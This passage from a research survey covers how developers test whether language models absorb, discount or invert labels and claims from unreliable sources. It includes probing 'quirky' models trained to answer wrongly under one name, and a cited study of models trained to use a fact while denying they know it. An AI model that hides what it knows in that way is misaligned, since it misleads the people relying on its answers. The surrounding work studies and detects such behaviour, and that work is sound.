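The most direct test uses facts that the model can learn about only from C's labels. The developer can invent a document, ask C yes/no questions about it, and train the model on C's answers without showing it the document. The developer then asks the model the same questions without naming a source. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, a model that absorbed C's labels gets 10% right, one that discounted them guesses and gets 50%, and one that inverted them gets 90%. A hundred questions are enough to tell these apart, since a model that guesses gets between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time.

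To test how the model handles conflicting labels, the developer asks both B and C about another invented document, much as Berglund and colleagues gave two conflicting descriptions of each test chatbot. B and C disagree on 74% of the questions, and B is right on 97% of those. A model that treats their labels alike has no basis for choosing between them and gets half of these questions right, while a model that discounts or inverts C's labels gives B's answer. On the other 26%, B and C agree, but their shared answer is right only 31% of the time, because C's label is stronger evidence against it than B's is for it. On these questions, a model that discounts C's labels gives the shared answer and gets 31% right, while one that inverts them gives the opposite answer and gets 69% right.

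Conflicts between written claims need more care, because one claim may sound more likely than the other. To isolate the effect of the source, *Whose Facts Win?* uses equally plausible claims and controls for models' tendency to favour particular positions and words.

If the training examples name their source, the developer can also train a second copy of the model with A's mark on C's labels. Suppose the model fully trusts anything with A's mark. If the first copy absorbed C's labels under C's mark, the two copies give the same answers. If it discounted them, it was guessing, so the copies disagree on half of the answers. If it inverted them, the copies disagree on every answer. This test works even if the developer doesn't know the right answers.

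| Test | Absorbed | Discounted | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C labelled the fact: right answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| B and C disagree: right answers | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| B and C agree: right answers | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| A's mark replaces C's: answers that change | 0% | 50% | 100% |

These scores apply to a model that remembers every label and knows nothing else about the facts. Real models forget some labels and guess better than chance on some subjects. The developer can allow for both by training two reference models, one without C's labels and one with C's labels reversed. A model should score like the first if it discounted C's labels and like the second if it inverted them. Compared with a similar baseline, the model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained hadn't fully discounted its unreliable source. Each model needs several training runs, because runs on the same flipped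 labels can give very different results.

An average score can also hide differences between topics. A model that learned C's labels on half of the topics and inverted them on the other half would get 50% right on C's facts, the same as a model that discounted all of them. The developer therefore has to compare scores by topic, especially if the labeller may lie selectively.

### What the model still knows

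A model may answer correctly under A's name and wrongly under C's because it has learned to imitate both. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether such a model still represents the right answer when it gives the wrong one. They fine-tuned each of eight models (0.4 to 12 billion weights) separately on 12 sets of yes/no questions. The training answers were right when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and systematically wrong when "Bob" did.

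Bob's errors follow a plausible false rule, such as accepting a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. Reversing his answers wouldn't reliably give the right ones, because he and Alice both correctly reject sums that are wrong in other ways.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activity in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best type scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

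Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. A developer who probed only a late layer might conclude that the model had absorbed Bob's errors.

Two methods that search for a truth direction without labelled examples did worse, closing 54% of the gap. They also don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to decide.

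They also trained a detector on the model's activity when it answered Alice's easy questions, so that it would flag anything unusual. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, although its training included no examples of untruthful answers.

These results show that training on Bob's wrong answers left the model's knowledge largely intact. They don't show that the model learned anything true from those answers, because the model also had Alice's correct answers. A developer looking for inversion would have to apply the probe to facts that only C had labelled.

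Later studies have reused this design, including *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which applied it to a different type of network, and *MechELK* (2026). In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Their best methods for extracting the fact involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internal activity.

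### Claims that the model reads in a prompt

The experiments with warnings showed that a model can reject a claim in a prompt and still absorb it in training. A developer therefore has to test separately how the model treats C's claims when they appear in a prompt.

For a multiple-choice question, the developer can measure how far a source's claim shifts the log-odds of the option it names. If there are four options and the source is right with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule gives a shift of

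ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero when r is 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and −1.10 when r is 10%. A model that discounts the source therefore doesn't shift toward or away from the named option, while one that inverts the source shifts away from it.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* compared two small models with this formula. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved slightly towards an option suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They did move away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer, so they could use a direct denial but didn't infer one from a source's bad record.

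Larger models have a similar weakness with real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named site gave a different one, and asked again. The models were barely more likely to change their answers for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability did. Newer and larger models were no better. Simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the site's reliability before answering again.

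A model can fail such a test either because it misjudges the source or because it doesn't act on a correct judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes this distinction from the study of news sites. It also cites evidence that models can learn whom to trust from a record of past answers in the prompt.

### Flipped examples in a prompt

Another way to test a model is to put examples with flipped labels in its prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that large models of the time followed the flipped labels and small ones mostly ignored them. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% when every label was flipped. A model may reasonably take the examples as defining what the labels mean in this task, so following flipped labels isn't necessarily a sign of gullibility.

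Newer small models can be affected by flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right 90.4% of the time without examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight whose labels were flipped. Its accuracy would have stayed near 90% if it had discounted the flipped examples, and fallen to about 10% if it had followed them consistently. Instead, the flipped examples made its answers inconsistent.

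*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on tasks where they had to work out a rule from examples. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were right. Probes found both the right and the wrong rule in the early and middle layers, but found a preference between them only in the late layers. As with Bob's answers, the model represented information that didn't appear in its output.

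The kind of labelling error matters in prompts, as it does in training. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) mislabelled half of the pool from which it drew its prompt examples. Random wrong labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while wrong labels close to the right one lowered it by 19.3. Examples that all carry the same misleading label are worse still. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that they reduced every model tested to 12% accuracy or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were shuffled.

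In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples that consistently follow a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific law of physics. They hinted in the prompts that the rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory, and then asked for the real answer. Of the answers that matched either the true or the false rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's matched the true one, compared with 14–45% for five other recent models. Among Qwen3 models without chat training, larger ones were better at learning from examples in general but slightly worse at rejecting false rules.

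Li and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of examples that did and didn't apply to the question. This made the models better at both following valid examples and rejecting false rules.

### Unreliable documents

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models can ignore an untrustworthy document when told to. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources and, when answering questions, to say "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available.

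The table gives failure rates in per cent for a post in the style of 4chan. A model failed if it answered from the post alone, if it didn't give the encyclopedia's answer when the two conflicted, or if it used the post's claim in a summary.

| Model | Post alone | Conflict with encyclopedia | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |
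| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

The two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, almost always preferred the encyclopedia, but they relied on the post when it was the only source. A developer who tested only cases where the sources conflicted would conclude that these models had learned to discount the post. The models could identify the better sources when asked. Gemini sometimes labelled a document unreliable but later used its claims, so part of the problem was failing to act on a correct judgement. These models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

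### Changing only the trust label

Swapping source marks in a prompt is easier than swapping them in training because it doesn't require a second model. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models claims to check, with evidence marked as coming from high-trust or low-trust sources. They then swapped the marks and left the evidence unchanged. In their view, the marks should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

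Confidence and requests for evidence nearly always changed as intended. But the swap also changed 4–23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which is a defensible response when trust in the evidence falls. Reversals between "supports" and "refutes", which are harder to defend, made up 13–40% of the changes in the main test.

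Reinforcement learning raised the share of changed verdicts for the larger Qwen3 model from 10.5% to 15.0%, although trust was not part of the reward. Reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, so the whole increase came from changes to or from "not enough information". The increase probably occurred partly because every training claim with low-trust evidence was false, which made the mark a useful shortcut. Su and colleagues also trained models on each claim with both versions of the marks and the same correct verdict. This reduced verdict changes in the smaller model from 8.9% to 7.8%, but had no detectable effect in the larger one.

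The right response to a swap depends on what the source supplies. A fact-checker can judge the evidence directly, so the mark should matter less. C supplies only a yes or a no, so a model that ignored C's name would have no way to discount the label.

The effect of a mark also depends on which output the developer measures. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work about 4.9 on average when it was marked as their own and 4.5 when marked as another's. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also found a small effect on ratings, but the models corrected every wrong answer whichever source was named. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), models' judgements of logical fallacies stayed stable when the source mark changed.

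### Resistance without blanket distrust

A model that ignores every claim would pass many of these tests but couldn't learn from an honest source. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, built the MIST benchmark to detect such models. It has four versions of each of its 1,000 questions, with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint. The main measure is the share of questions that a model gets right without a hint but wrong with the misleading one. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across 23 models, a misleading hint lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average.

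The training method SCOPE applies DPO to questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but incorrectly after a misleading one. It teaches the model to prefer the right answer in all four versions of the question. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B as percentages.

| Method | Right, no hint | Right, misleading hint | Right, correct hint | Right answers lost to misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
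| None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 21.6 |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

Training only on misleading hints made the model less accurate with a correct hint than with none. It had apparently learned to treat any hint as evidence against the answer it named, and so inverted honest sources too. SCOPE avoided this, but a simple warning in the prompt protected the model from misleading hints almost as well as SCOPE did and reduced accuracy only slightly elsewhere. Results were similar for Qwen3-4B, where SCOPE reduced the share of right answers lost from 35.0% to 16.3% and a warning reduced it to 18.3%.

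The misleading and correct hints in MIST come from the same kinds of source and sound about equally confident, so a model can tell them apart only by working out the answer itself. MIST therefore tests whether a model checks a claim against its own reasoning, not whether it has learned that a particular source is unreliable. To test whether it has learned this, a developer would have to give C a consistent record of wrong answers and then ask questions the model can't answer on its own.
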